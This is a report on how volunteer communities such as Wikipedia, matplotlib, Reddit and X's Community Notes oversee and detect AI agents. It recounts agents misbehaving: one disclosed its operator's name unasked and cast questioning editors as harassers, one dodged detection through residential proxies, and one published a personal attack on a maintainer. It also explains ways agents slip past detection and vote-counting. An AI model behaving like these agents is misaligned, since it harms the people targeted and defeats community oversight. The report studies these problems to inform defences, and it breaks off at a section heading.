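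Approval covers only the stated task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. The group can withdraw approval from an operator who abuses it, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot without warning. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. Headbomb, an editor quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving licence, because driving without one can get you into trouble even if you drive well, and holding one doesn't excuse harming people.

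The arrangement works because it ties the bot to a person the community can reach. The operator has to repair any damage and make sure questions get a civil answer. They should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. An operator who ignores complaints risks losing their own standing as an editor.

The approval process suits narrow tasks much better than it suits AI agents. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. This includes spelling corrections, since a program may "correct" a misspelling inside a quotation. Writing a whole article depends on context far more, so an agent that does this would be unlikely to pass. A trial would also reveal less about an agent than about a simple script. A script that has handled fifty pages properly will probably handle the next five thousand the same way, but an agent's behaviour varies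 with what it reads, and its operator can switch it to a different model the day after the trial ends.

### The case of TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers had to deal with an agent that had skipped the procedure and was writing articles related to AI safety and forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's list of its articles, which includes Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, dates the first edits to the first week of March, although the agent later wrote that it had been editing for weeks. The Long Bets article was good enough to pass a casual check, but patrollers recognised its style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

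According to ForkLog, a volunteer called SecretSpectre was the first to notice the account. When SecretSpectre contacted the agent, it replied that it was an AI. Its operator had built it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. The agent then added a notice to its user page, declaring that an AI agent ran the account and taking responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. The declaration did not count as approval, and Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the agent for running as an unapproved bot.

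Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what it had been for. The agent answered at length the next day and included the full name of the person it described as its operator. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, but its editors had no precedent for deciding who was to blame when a program did so, or whether the name was correct.

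The agent then posted a formal complaint. It accused an editor of calling it a slur ("clanker"), described an attempt to halt it through its underlying model as harassment, and treated questions about its operator as a personal attack. Because the block kept it off the noticeboards, it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint for it. Administrators then also removed its access to the talk page.

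The agent then wrote on a blog hosted by GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that the block was fair, but it portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile and left out the complaint. It also posted about the episode on Moltbook, where another agent replied with sympathetic advice.

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs told 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding them. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. He also admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are weak evidence of what an agent will do unprompted. His remarks also show how much he disagreed with the community. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he later accused Wikipedia's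 editors of burying their heads in the sand.

Volunteers dealt with the articles fairly quickly, without needing a new rule, and spent most of their effort on what happened after the block. Blocked accounts can still use their talk page so that a person can explain or appeal, but an agent can fill it with arguments for as long as someone keeps replying. The Wikipedian concludes that TomWikiAssist caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

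Editors were also lucky that the agent admitted what it was. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits across a range of articles. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When editors confronted it, the account went quiet, and an administrator blocked it. The volunteers caught it only because they recognised its writing as AI-generated, and they have no count of the agents that write well enough to escape notice.

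### The rules that followed

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors had been debating the subject since long before TomWikiAssist, so the timing is weak evidence that the agent prompted the ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes an earlier policy that let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that met certain criteria. Willison (2025) reproduces a guideline of 24 November 2025 that went a little further, but it only ruled out using language models to generate new articles from scratch, so an agent could still have rewritten half of an existing article without breaking it.

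Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the wider ban. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article from Wikipedia's newspaper, Lebleu recalls that the community had been divided but that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were turning to genuine worry.

Maiberg, reporting for 404 Media, and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* both give the vote as 40 to 2. A count of 44 to 2 has also circulated but is less well documented. Support was about 95% on either count. It is a separate question whether so few people can legitimately make rules for a site with so many readers.

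The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article into English, if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Quartz notes that the guideline also warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

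For *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) spoke to editors who welcomed the ban on AI text because it was simple, and to one, David Lovett, who thought it too lenient. The ban would not obviously apply to an agent that only corrects dates or moves articles between categories, because such an agent generates no prose. Volunteers would have to rely on the older bot policy to oversee it.

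A ban on new text also doesn't remove the text that is already there. An agent that made four edits an hour, day and night, for three days would leave 288 edits to check. At ten minutes per edit, that would take a volunteer 48 hours. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo such contributions without reviewing each one.

Editors must first have established that the account has a history of using AI. The account must also be blocked or have made no more than five article edits in the past 30 days. If a block is still active, it must not be under appeal or discussion, and the account's owner must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. Finally, the contributions must match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Contributions made before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT,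 are very unlikely to qualify.

An editor who removes text this way should link to the discussion that justifies it and invite others to restore whatever is worth keeping. If the account was the only significant contributor to an article, the editor can propose deleting the whole page. If nobody removes the proposal within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article.

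Any editor can reverse a removal, but must take responsibility for the text by checking the content and every source, rewriting where necessary, and getting agreement if others still object. An editor can also ask for a deleted article back on these terms. The guideline moves the 48 hours of work from the people who doubt the text to anyone who wants to keep it.

Some accurate edits will be lost because nobody has time to save them. That seems acceptable when an agent wrote them, since no person loses work they cared about. It is harsher on someone who wrote half of their edits by hand and half with a chatbot, and who has since stopped visiting the site. The condition about timing and pattern should protect some of that person's writing, but only if other editors look carefully.

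### A refused contribution to matplotlib

Volunteers who maintain free software have the same problem with code. The February 2026 dispute at matplotlib began with a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy jobs for beginners. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh was following the project's policy when he closed the contribution from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent. Fuqua, in *Agentic smack down*, explains that such tasks exist to teach newcomers how a project works, which an agent doesn't need. Fuqua quotes the matplotlib developer Tim Hoffmann on the underlying difficulty: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code."

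The attack on Shambaugh was about 1,100 words long. Activity records that The Shamblog compiled from GitHub show that the agent published it eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. The anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment. They said that they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and that they usually sent the agent only a few words at a time. After the complaints began, their only correction was to tell the agent "you should act more professional", and they left it running for another six days.

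The operator's account may be untrue. The Shamblog estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent's personality file contained an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right, and described it as a "scientific programming God". The agent could also edit that file, and the operator could not say when some of the lines had appeared.

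Shambaugh replied on GitHub that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible. He wrote that such an attack would normally bring an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the case developed. He spent hours that day drafting his own account of the attack. He had the time and technical knowledge to do this, and he doubts that the next thousand targets will. When the operator finally contacted him, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

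Other projects were already changing who may contribute. Four days before the attack, Willison (2026) described Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that lets a project accept contributions only from people whom a trusted member has vouched for. A project can also "denounce" people to shut them out, and it decides who may vouch and on what grounds. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, the tool can automatically close submissions from people who haven't been vouched for, and projects can share their lists so that a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to start again at another.

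Some projects preferred to restrict newcomers' use of AI. The *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* would stop first-time contributors to SciPy, a scientific software library, from submitting AI-written code. A participant in that discussion pointed to mypy, a tool for checking Python code, whose project lets established contributors use AI but closes newcomers' submissions if a model wrote most of them with little human input. Within two weeks of the attack on Shambaugh, the developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, were voting on whether to copy matplotlib's AI policy.

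Under all these rules, maintainers judge the person behind the code, because judging the code itself takes a lot of work. The software company Vercel applies the same idea to agents. According to Latent Space's *PR not welcome*, Vercel uses its own agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. It trusts them more than agents that community members run, because it knows its own agents' instructions and their record on each type of bug. A volunteer project could do something similar if it had the money to run its own agents.

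### Where volunteer oversight breaks down

Volunteers who oversee agents have to keep up with software that doesn't tire. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person could, even a person with a chatbot. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who complained that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Deliberation also takes time. The Village Pump discussion about agents had drawn over 140 comments from more than 36 people by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it. Few communities have as many moderators as r/science, and even it had more than 11,000 subscribers for each of its 1,200 moderators.

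Presumptive removal and Vouch respond to this by shifting more of the work to contributors or their supporters. But presumptive removal saves time only after someone has identified the account, and Vouch saves time by turning strangers away. Software can do some of the remaining work. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* notes that editors often use AI-based tools to detect vandalism and alert administrators.

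Local rules also vary widely, and operators may struggle to find them. In October 2025 the editor Piotr Konieczny asked, in a comment published by The Signpost (2025), which policy justified administrators' blocks for using language models. The English and German Wikipedias still have different rules. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that German editors voted 208 to 108, a month before the English ban, to prohibit AI text on discussion pages as well as in articles.

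Some of this variety is useful. The successful communities Ostrom studied fitted their rules to local conditions, and a photography subreddit has good reason to care about generated images that a programming forum can ignore. The largest communities are the most likely to have rules on AI, so the share of users covered by such rules is higher than the share of subreddits that have them. Unwritten rules are harder to defend, because an operator who deploys an agent in a hundred communities will not spend a few weeks watching each one to learn its customs, as a person can.

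The new entry rules could harm newcomers most. A student who has never contributed to a software project has nobody to vouch for them, and looks much like an agent to a busy maintainer. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors who act in good faith, so GitHub leaves its own controls optional. Shared lists might reduce the burden on people who are already trusted elsewhere, but they could also spread one project's unfair judgement to many others.

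Projects can soften this by keeping some work for beginners, as matplotlib does, and by telling them plainly what to do. The r/science experiment is encouraging because a notice about strict rules brought in more newcomers. But those newcomers didn't have to find a sponsor first, and nobody has shown that a clear notice would have the same effect where they do.

A small group can come to control the process, a charge the Bot Approvals Group faced early on. According to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), editors worried that the group had chosen its own members, and in May 2007 one proposed abolishing it as a "massive bureaucracy". The group survived and tried letting any editor with relevant experience join. The trial ended after a member who had joined this way rushed through approval of a bot that did not meet the rules.

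Wikipedia has kept a skilled group but made it work in public. The community now approves the members, anyone can comment on a request, and the decisions are archived. The bot policy also warns that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often caused trouble once the wider community noticed. Openness helps only if enough people have the energy to read what the group does, so the shortage of volunteers also makes the community easier to capture.

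Finally, a community can enforce its rules only on its own site. Wikipedia's editors could stop TomWikiAssist from posting on Wikipedia but not on its blog or on Moltbook. Matplotlib's maintainers could not make anyone take down the attack on Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun's operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

Publicity sometimes makes up for this. Both operators explained themselves after the press or a large online audience took an interest, and one agent stopped. But neither operator had to respond, and most incidents will get no press coverage. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) predicted that harassment by agents would become more common, and was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples.

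## How can anyone tell that an account is run by an AI agent?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted AI-written comments from 34 accounts made to look like those of ordinary members. The subreddit, which Ho (2025) reports had 3.8 million members, banned undisclosed AI comments. Its volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

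The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that picked out suitable new posts and assigned each at random to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" version used a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the subreddit. For each post the system wrote 16 replies, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the accounts were not quite agents, though other members would have seen no difference.

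On r/changemyview, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Ordinary members' direct replies earned one about 3% of the time. The rate was 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for community-aligned ones.

These figures may overstate the models' advantage. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that had since disappeared. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The human baseline also includes careless replies, whereas each AI comment was selected as the best of 16. Some AI comments relied on invented experience, from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Humans might also persuade people by inventing experience. Still, the personalised comments ranked in the 98th percentile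 even among experienced members with a record of changing minds. The profiling seems to have added little, since the generic comments did almost as well.

According to the draft, members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This doesn't show that nobody suspected it, because some members may have kept their suspicions out of the threads. In their announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators had to reassure members that one of the subreddit's rules didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts.

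Reddit's spam filters did better, eventually shadowbanning 21 of the 34 accounts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, in a copy posted by Administrata. But the filters may have reacted to how new accounts behaved, without anyone at Reddit realising that AI wrote the comments. The moderators got their list of the removed accounts from the researchers.

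The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, as a disclosure step in their approved study. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told members on 26 April. They named the 13 accounts that were still active, and locked the comments but left them up. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, but it called the risks minimal and said it had no legal power to stop publication. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, who called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and, as 404 Media reports, made formal legal demands of the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Gilbert,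 of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The moderators could not identify the accounts that broke their rule, and Reddit, which could hide accounts, seems not to have known that AI agents ran these ones. Centralised and community oversight both need a way to recognise an agent, and the table lists four.

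| Approach | Who runs it | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judging text and behaviour | The host's software, moderators and readers | The account resembles known agents |
| Voluntary labels | The operator, on a label the host displays | The operator admits that the account is automated |
| Signed identification | The agent's provider signs, and the site checks | The request came from the holder of a particular key |
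| Proof of a person | An outside issuer or the user's own device, and the site checks | A person took part at the moment of the check |

### Judging text and behaviour

The Zurich experiment is useful evidence on detection because the researchers disclosed all their accounts, so outsiders can count the ones that went undetected. Wikipedia's patrollers recognised TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind by their style, which suggests that practised readers can do well, but the patrollers don't know how many agents they missed. Most readers have less practice, and Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman concluded in 2023 that the rules of thumb people use to spot AI-generated language are flawed. The models have improved since then.

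An account's behaviour can reveal that an AI agent runs it, even when its text doesn't. Reddit uses posting speed as one signal, according to Biometric Update. But the Zurich comments averaged only about nine a day in total, or one every four days from each account, and the random delays before posting would have defeated a simple test for instant replies. A commercial operator that posted faster would be easier to detect.

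Detecting AI-written text is also different from detecting an account run by an AI agent, because people use chatbots to write posts too. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has declined to police AI-written text across the site, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the company concentrates on whether a person is behind the account. A style detector could therefore help r/changemyview enforce its own rule but mislead Reddit about whether a person runs an account.

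This approach leads to false accusations against honest users, which can outnumber correct accusations when agents are rare, as in the base-rate example. Reddit plans to use reports from users, including informal comments that call an account a bot. This might catch more agents, but it might also let people target someone whose opinions they dislike. PPC Land notes that Huffman's announcement described no specific safeguards against this.

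Even heavy enforcement may fail to restore trust. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Digg* that the relaunched site used its own tools and outside vendors to ban tens of thousands of accounts before it closed its open beta. Digg's chief executive blamed bots, although Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) says the site had also struggled to attract users.

### Voluntary labels

Asking operators to declare their agents takes much less work. Developers can register automated accounts with Reddit, which marks them with an "[App]" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the label began to appear on account profiles on 31 March 2026. Readers can see from the label that an account is automated, and moderators can write rules for labelled accounts.

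The burden on honest users is small, but some will get a label that misdescribes them. A volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores could receive the [App] label even if they write all their comments by hand. Huffman acknowledged that such cases are unclear and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those a person controls.

The more serious weakness is that operators can choose not to register. The Zurich researchers knew that r/changemyview required disclosure, but ignored the rule because following it would have made their study unfeasible. Operators who want to sell something or win an argument have a similar reason not to disclose. Where a community bans agents altogether, declaring one is likely to get it blocked, as TomWikiAssist's operator discovered. Laws requiring disclosure could penalise operators who don't comply, but only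 if someone can find them.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes a more hopeful argument, borrowed from economics. If operators can prove they are trustworthy, the most trustworthy will do so, which makes the rest look worse on average. The next most trustworthy then have a reason to prove it too, and this continues until offering no proof suggests that an operator has something to hide.

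This could work in a marketplace where everyone knows they are dealing with AI assistants. On an ordinary forum, however, most unlabelled accounts belong to people, so an agent's account looks like a person's if its operator doesn't label it.

### Signed identification

A label can also be false, because programs usually announce a name when they connect to a site, and any other program can copy it. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a Wikimedia Foundation presentation, that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". If the foundation responds by limiting traffic under that name, it may also limit the real AIbot.

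The Web Bot Auth working group is developing a remedy at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. An agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor who copies the address still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

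The site can now recognise the same agent, or at least the same provider, across visits. It can limit or block the address, or look up any information it has about that address. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an agent's provider would state the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is benign. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another, because the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The signature doesn't have to cover the text of a post. An unsigned request could come from a person or an agent, since ordinary people's browsers don't sign their requests. An agent that controls a normal browser on its owner's laptop could send unsigned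 requests and look much like its owner.

If a company runs agents for a million customers and signs for all of them with one address, a forum that blocks the address because of one customer's agent will also block all the others.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more precise ID, which would refer to a single instance of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would come with facts such as who runs the system, how it performed in safety tests and whether it has caused trouble before. If an instance created others, their IDs could point back to it. A forum could then see that fifty apparently independent agents came from the same instance and treat them as one participant.

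Someone could alter such an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures address most of these problems when a company runs the agents. They help less when operators run models on their own machines, because no outside company vouches for the ID's contents. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, and think that agents without IDs should still have access to services, though perhaps at a slower rate.

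An ID can also identify the agent's operator, if it is designed to. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers. To obtain one, the operator must log in with an ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use, so a reader who finds fabricated data knows who is responsible. This suits journals, because scientists already publish under their own names. On a forum where people use pseudonyms, the same rule would reveal the identity of anyone who ran an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should link to information that identifies the user.

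### Proof that a person is there

The alternative is for people to prove that they are people, using what Adler and colleagues call a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that someone is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. It might do this in person or by relying on a document that the person had to appear in person to get. The person keeps the credential on a phone or computer. When a site requests it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the visitor holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used on that site. The site doesn't receive the person's name, and the issuer doesn't receive a record of which site they visited.

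The credential makes bans harder to evade, because a person whose account a site has closed can't keep opening new ones. It also makes it harder for one operator to run many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. If a site accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, a person could open five accounts, and an operator who wanted fifty would need the credentials of ten people. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, even though this weakens the limit, because it gives people a choice and spreads power.

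But the credential doesn't show who writes the posts, because its holder can verify an account and then hand it to an agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people do this in bulk, if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used. They argue that credentials would still reduce the scale of deception, which is true of schemes that need thousands of accounts. But MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, needed only one. The Zurich team could have posted nine comments a day from one or two verified accounts, although readers would have found it easier to doubt an account that claimed to be both a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

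Reddit's human verification, announced on 25 March 2026, is a more limited version of this idea. It applies only to accounts that show signs of automation, and Reddit may restrict those that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first methods were Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a secret stored on a device, which its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a touch. Using one suggests that a person was present, but not that each account has a different person, so an operator with fifty suspicious accounts could presumably verify them all by touching the sensor fifty times.

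Huffman also named World ID as a possible method. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes systems of this type, which scan a person's iris to check that they are unique and use zero-knowledge proofs to keep them anonymous. This would close the gap left by passkeys, but it would demand much more of a user whom the software has flagged by mistake. Reddit's least preferred method is a government ID checked by an outside company, which it plans to use only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. In the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Huffman said that Reddit wanted to confirm that an account had a human user without learning the user's identity.

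### The price of checking people

Labels and signatures identify only those agents whose operators want them to be recognised. Checks on people also hinder dishonest operators, but they burden everyone else, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Good cryptography only partly prevents that harm. Someone living under an authoritarian government may doubt that a credential is anonymous and stop posting, even if it is. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identification, so a system based on it would initially exclude many of them. A hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials, without reading their posts. And if verified accounts become common, readers may start to dismiss anyone who hasn't verified, whatever their reason.

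Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over who can take part. Having several issuers helps only if sites accept several, and a small forum will probably accept whichever one or two are easiest to install. Commercial interests make this worse. Engadget describes the company behind World ID as run by Sam Altman, who is also chief executive of OpenAI, so he would have a stake both in the AI that makes it necessary to prove you are human and in the means of proving it. Several of the main contributors to *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI or Microsoft when they wrote it. That is a reason to want other issuers, though it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

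Checks may also spread to more users. Reddit promised in March that verification would be rare. In October, Huffman announced that the site would become a "primarily logged-in experience", according to *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026). Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) gives unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. Huffman had business reasons too, and logging in demands much less than proving one's identity. But a measure aimed partly at bots will affect everyone who reads Reddit without an account.

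Adler and colleagues worry that if nothing is done and deception gets bad enough, sites will turn to far more intrusive checks that tie a legal name to everything a person does online. A well-designed credential could prevent that. The case for it is strongest on sites where someone with many accounts could change an outcome, such as a vote, and weakest where people seek support with something they would tell nobody else.

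### Would it be enough to identify the agents?

One reply to the objection is that sites should identify agents and leave people alone. The Web Bot Auth draft comes close to this. People don't have to do anything, and Meunier and Major write that the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. It also doesn't need a central issuer, because anyone with a web address can publish a key. Operators lose some privacy, particularly if they run a single agent from a personal website, but the draft advises against keys tied to an individual.

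The reply works only while sites leave unsigned accounts alone, and those accounts include every agent whose operator wants to hide it. To find these hidden agents, a site must go back to judging text and behaviour or start checking people. If it requires every visitor to present an agent's signature or proof of personhood, people again bear the full burden of verification.

Signing may even make each remaining flag less likely to be correct. If 600,000 of the 1 million agents in the base-rate example sign and the site stops looking for them, the detector will flag 380,000 of the other agents and still wrongly flag the same 990,000 people. The share of flagged accounts that belong to agents falls from 49% to 28%.

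Signed identification is still useful for managing cooperative agents. It lets a community admit a useful agent without also admitting its impostors, and it gives honest operators a reason to declare themselves if signed agents get better access than unknown bots. A site that adopts it will still need as much protection as before against agents that don't cooperate.

Adler and colleagues suggest strengthening such identification by having an agent prove that someone with a personhood credential vouches for it. Only people who run agents would need the credential. A site could link several agents to the same person without learning who that person is, and could suspend the person's right to vouch for agents if one of them did harm. If GitHub had required this of declared agents, it could have stopped MJ Rathbun's operator from vouching for a replacement. But Shambaugh would still not have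 known whom to ask to take down the article about him.

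## Can crowd voting still work when AI agents write and vote?

Voting, rating and flagging take less effort from each person than any other form of community oversight. If 200 readers of a programming forum each spend five seconds voting on an answer, they spend about 17 minutes in total, but no single reader notices the effort. The forum's software can then hide an answer that many readers have voted down, or alert a moderator to one that several have flagged.

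Crowd voting works only if each account is roughly one person. Thirty readers who know that a command deletes backups can vote down an answer that recommends it, but if an AI agent posted the answer, its operator could use fifty agents to vote it back up. Reddit already revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day. People can also break this assumption without bad intent. Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, traced its most active account to a cybersecurity startup that used an automated process to publish notes on crypto scams.

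Community Notes is the best place to study how AI agents affect crowd voting, because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, and since September 2025 has let AI systems write notes for people to vote on.

### How Community Notes counts votes

The system began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to a post and rate one another's notes as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful, and researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, which uses bridging to give more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

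The software treats the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict each one with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here *u* is the rater and *n* is the note. The term μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than most. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for generous raters and shared viewpoints, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

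Nobody tells the software what anyone's politics are. It works out all these numbers together from past ratings, by looking for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of all i_u² and i_n², plus μ²) + 0.03 × (sum of all f_u² and f_n²)

The last two parts are penalties that pull every value towards zero. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so when a shared viewpoint could explain a note's good ratings, the software attributes them mostly to that viewpoint. Suppose μ is 0.3 and only raters with a viewpoint of +1 see a note, and all of them call it Helpful. Then i_n and f_n must add up to the remaining 0.7. The split with the smallest penalty gives 0.58 to f_n and only 0.12 to i_n, however many of these raters vote.

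In the 2022 version, a note appeared on X if i_n was at least 0.40, and the software labelled it unhelpful if i_n was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings. The software ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time and those who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters.

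The threshold is still in use. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule as i_n above 0.4 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that are too slanted. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) still uses i_n as the helpfulness score in its analysis, which runs X's official code on the data up to May 2026.

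The table compares two invented notes, with μ = 0.3, all raters equally generous (i_u = 0) and each rater's viewpoint either +1 or −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Slant, f_n | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Average if nine raters in ten are at +1 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
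| Average if the two sides are equal in number | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

With nine raters in ten on one side, note B has the higher average and would win a plain vote, but it fails under bridging because the other side finds it worthless. When both sides have rated a note many times, i_n is close to the midpoint of the two sides' average ratings, minus μ, almost regardless of how large each side is. For note B that is (0.84 + 0.00)/2 − 0.3, or 0.12.

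### What the notes achieve

Notes that pass seem to change what people believe and share. In a December 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than users who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction for bridging was about 26%. The 26% estimate is probably more reliable than the 41% one, because the team had used the first survey to choose its algorithm from several candidates. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

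Later studies found larger effects on sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which reposts fell 46% once a note was attached, and another in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

Truong and colleagues report that between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of the notes contributors proposed, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then most posts are past their peak. If a post has already collected 80% of its reposts, a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% lowers the total by only 9%.

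Many, though not all, of the unpublished notes should have been published. A study cited by Truong and colleagues found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. In their own simulations, which imitated rating patterns on X, the algorithm held back more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. Contributors were also losing interest. Among people who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, but by late 2024 that share had fallen to 44%. So the system was already short of notes and raters before AI agents arrived.

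### AI writes and people vote

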